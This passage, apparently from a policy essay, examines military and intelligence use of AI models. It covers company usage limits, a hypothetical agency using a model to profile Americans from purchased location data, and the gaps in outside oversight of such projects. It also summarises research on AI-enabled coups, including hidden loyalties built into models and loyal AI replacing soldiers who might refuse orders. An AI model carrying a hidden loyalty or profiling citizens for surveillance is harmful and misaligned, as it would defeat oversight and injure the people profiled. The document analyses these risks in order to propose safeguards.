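Khlaaf agrees with the Pentagon that companies should not decide how a country fights, but for a different reason. The law of war requires states to distinguish civilians from combatants and to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. A developer influences these judgements through the targets its model recommends and the requests it trains the model to refuse. Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies were gaining power over determinations "that are ultimately state obligations". Removing a model's restrictions would not satisfy her, because officers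 would still rely on a company's product to decide whom to attack.

Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* (2026) takes a milder view of company limits, arguing that they cannot replace a state's legal review of a new weapon but can add a layer of precaution. Only some states conduct these reviews, and their rigour varies. The United States has not joined the protocol that requires such reviews, though Pentagon policy calls for them.

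A developer cannot avoid these judgements altogether. Someone has to choose the training data and decide how the model should respond to a request to rank targets, and training a model never to refuse is also a choice. A state can take responsibility for such choices by specifying the behaviour it wants, testing for it and naming an official who answers for the result. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which the state would control the refusal rules, model versions, logs and final approval, and would treat commercial models as replaceable parts. The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu have not tested it.

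This would take a lot of expertise. The Pentagon has recently cut its independent weapons-testing office, so for now it may have to rely on developers for some of the judgements that Khlaaf wants it to make.

### An agency buys location data

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys a year of phone location records covering an American city. Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has already bought smartphone location data. The records come from apps and carry advertising codes instead of names. The agency asks a model to infer each owner's home from where the phone is overnight, match the address to other records, and write a profile listing the owner's workplace, place of worship, medical visits and political meetings.

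The purchase itself is probably legal. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar data. The ACLU and CDT say that no statute prohibits agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain, and that intelligence agencies read the constitutional protections narrowly.

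The agency would find it harder to justify the profiles. Pentagon rules require its intelligence units to have an authorised purpose for collecting information about Americans, and the Privacy Act restricts the records agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights. An official could not lawfully order profiles of people merely because they attended a protest. But the official might say that the agency had to process the whole dataset to find a foreign spy, and the Pentagon's own lawyers would be the first to judge that explanation.

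There are legitimate reasons to buy such data, which The Spokesman-Review notes can yield valuable intelligence about terrorists, criminals and foreign adversaries. Until recently, everyone else had some protection because the data was hard to analyse. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers, points out that an agency's staff could not read every message in a large database, and that a dissident could evade a keyword search by not using their own name. A model can read all the messages and infer whom they are about, and could score every citizen for presumed loyalty.

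An "any lawful use" clause removes a contractual limit on profiling that the law allows, but it gives the agency no new legal power. Under Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, the agency would have broken the contract even if its lawyers considered the purchase legal. Under a plain "any lawful use" clause, the developer could object only by arguing that the profiling was illegal. Astral Codex Ten adds that more uses can become lawful whenever the executive branch relaxes its own rules. The model might still refuse to write the profiles, and OpenAI's later terms explicitly mention purchased data.

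The agency's managers and lawyers would know about the project. Few people outside it would learn of it automatically, as the table shows.

| Outsider | What it would learn automatically | What it could find out by asking |
|---|---|---|
| Data broker | Who bought the data | Probably nothing about how the agency used it |
| Developer | Nothing, if others run the model on a classified network | Whatever the agency chose to tell it |
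| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Nothing, because the agency needs no order from it for a purchase | Nothing, unless the matter became part of a case before it |
| Congressional intelligence committees | What the agency considers important enough to report | Potentially a great deal, through hearings and demands for documents |
| Inspector general | Nothing, unless someone complains | The purchase records, prompts and profiles, if they still exist |
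| People in the profiles | Nothing | Very little, because the agency could classify the records |

Past government data purchases have become public mostly because someone investigated them. The ACLU and CDT brief cites a 2020 VICE investigation into the military's purchases of location data from ordinary apps, and a December 2023 letter from the NSA director to Senator Ron Wyden acknowledging that the agency bought records of Americans' internet traffic. Wyden had held up the confirmation of the next NSA director to get that information released. Legislative review worked in that case because a persistent senator already suspected what to ask about and could delay a confirmation the government wanted.

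### When software carries out the order

People who work for a government can refuse to carry out an unlawful order. Astral Codex Ten argues that this restrains leaders, who have to consider whether soldiers would fire on protesters or help overturn an election. Soldiers might even arrest the person who gave the order. A robotic force that always obeyed would remove this check.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that someone who wants to seize power normally needs many people to cooperate, but would need far fewer if AI could do the work of soldiers and officials. They describe three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with a hidden, built-in loyalty, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. They recommend that government AI systems obey the law and refuse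 to assist a coup, and that several institutions oversee access to them.

The paper's warning applies to companies as well as presidents, since a developer's staff would be well placed to build a hidden loyalty into a model. This gives some support to the Pentagon's demand to test what it buys. The warning is also an argument against a government version that refuses almost nothing, because such a model would help with an unlawful plan as readily as a lawful one.

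Human refusal has been an imperfect check, and many soldiers and officials have carried out unlawful orders. Astral Codex Ten mentions that Justice Department officials threatened to resign over a warrantless surveillance programme under President George W. Bush. They made the threats in 2004, more than two years after the programme began. The government then moved much of the collection to a different legal basis, and Congress did not end the bulk collection of phone records until 2015. Still, the threats forced the government to reconsider the programme's legality, which a model that simply processed the records would not have done.

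No military has a fully robotic force, so the argument about soldiers is mostly about the future. The argument about analysts is more urgent because agencies already use models for intelligence analysis, and a project that once needed a hundred analysts might soon need only a few. Fewer people could then object or tell an inspector what happened.

One reply is that the law already holds people responsible. Batt writes that "a war crime committed using AI is still a war crime." She notes that the United States has joined the Geneva Conventions and passed a War Crimes Act, and argues that both service members and Anthropic employees could face prosecution. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for crimes they order and for crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

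This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an officer could escape responsibility by blaming a model, but it does much less to replace the check that people provide when they refuse orders. Prosecution comes after the harm and requires evidence and a willing prosecutor. A president can pardon federal crimes, and a leader who succeeded in a coup would probably control the prosecutors too.

Developers could train models to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but a model may mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one, and the D.C. Circuit counted trained restrictions as part of the risk of using Claude. It would be more dependable to require several people from different offices to approve the most dangerous uses, such as any use of force inside the country. The system could send a record of each approval to an inspector outside the chain of command. People would still have some chance to refuse,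 and the model would not have to determine what is lawful.

### When a state runs the model alone

The arguments about suppliers could become irrelevant if governments can do without suppliers. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, now match commercial models on most tasks. A government that holds the weights can use them on its own terms, because no company can later withdraw them or impose a new policy. NSPM-11 permits this approach, since it tells agencies to adapt open-source as well as commercial technology and lets them build their own when a commercial product is unsuitable.

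Grogan is right about control, but he underestimates how much governments need the leading developers. The best closed models are still some months ahead of the best open-weight ones, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which an American intelligence agency has good reason to distrust. Hegseth wants soldiers to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to keep Claude, which he probably would not have done if an open-weight model had been as good.

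How much a supplier's limit matters depends on the task. A state that wants the best help in breaking into a well-defended network may have to accept a leading developer's terms. But a state that wants to turn location records into profiles probably needs only a competent model that is cheap to run on millions of records, and such models can already be downloaded. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance is therefore among the easier ones for a determined agency to avoid.

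If a state runs the model by itself, there is also no outside company to notice abuse. Wei and Shu's design would have the state log every prompt, model version and human approval, which would give an auditor plenty to examine. But they are concerned with protecting the state's authority from its suppliers, so their design does not ensure that anyone outside the state can read the log.

Only a rule that binds the agency itself would apply no matter which model the agency used. Congress could require agencies to report each purchase of Americans' data, name the official responsible for the purchase, and log every model they run on the data. An inspector could then compare data brokers' invoices with the log. If an agency had bought a year of location records and the log showed no model or analyst using them, the inspector would have good reason to ask what the agency had done with them.
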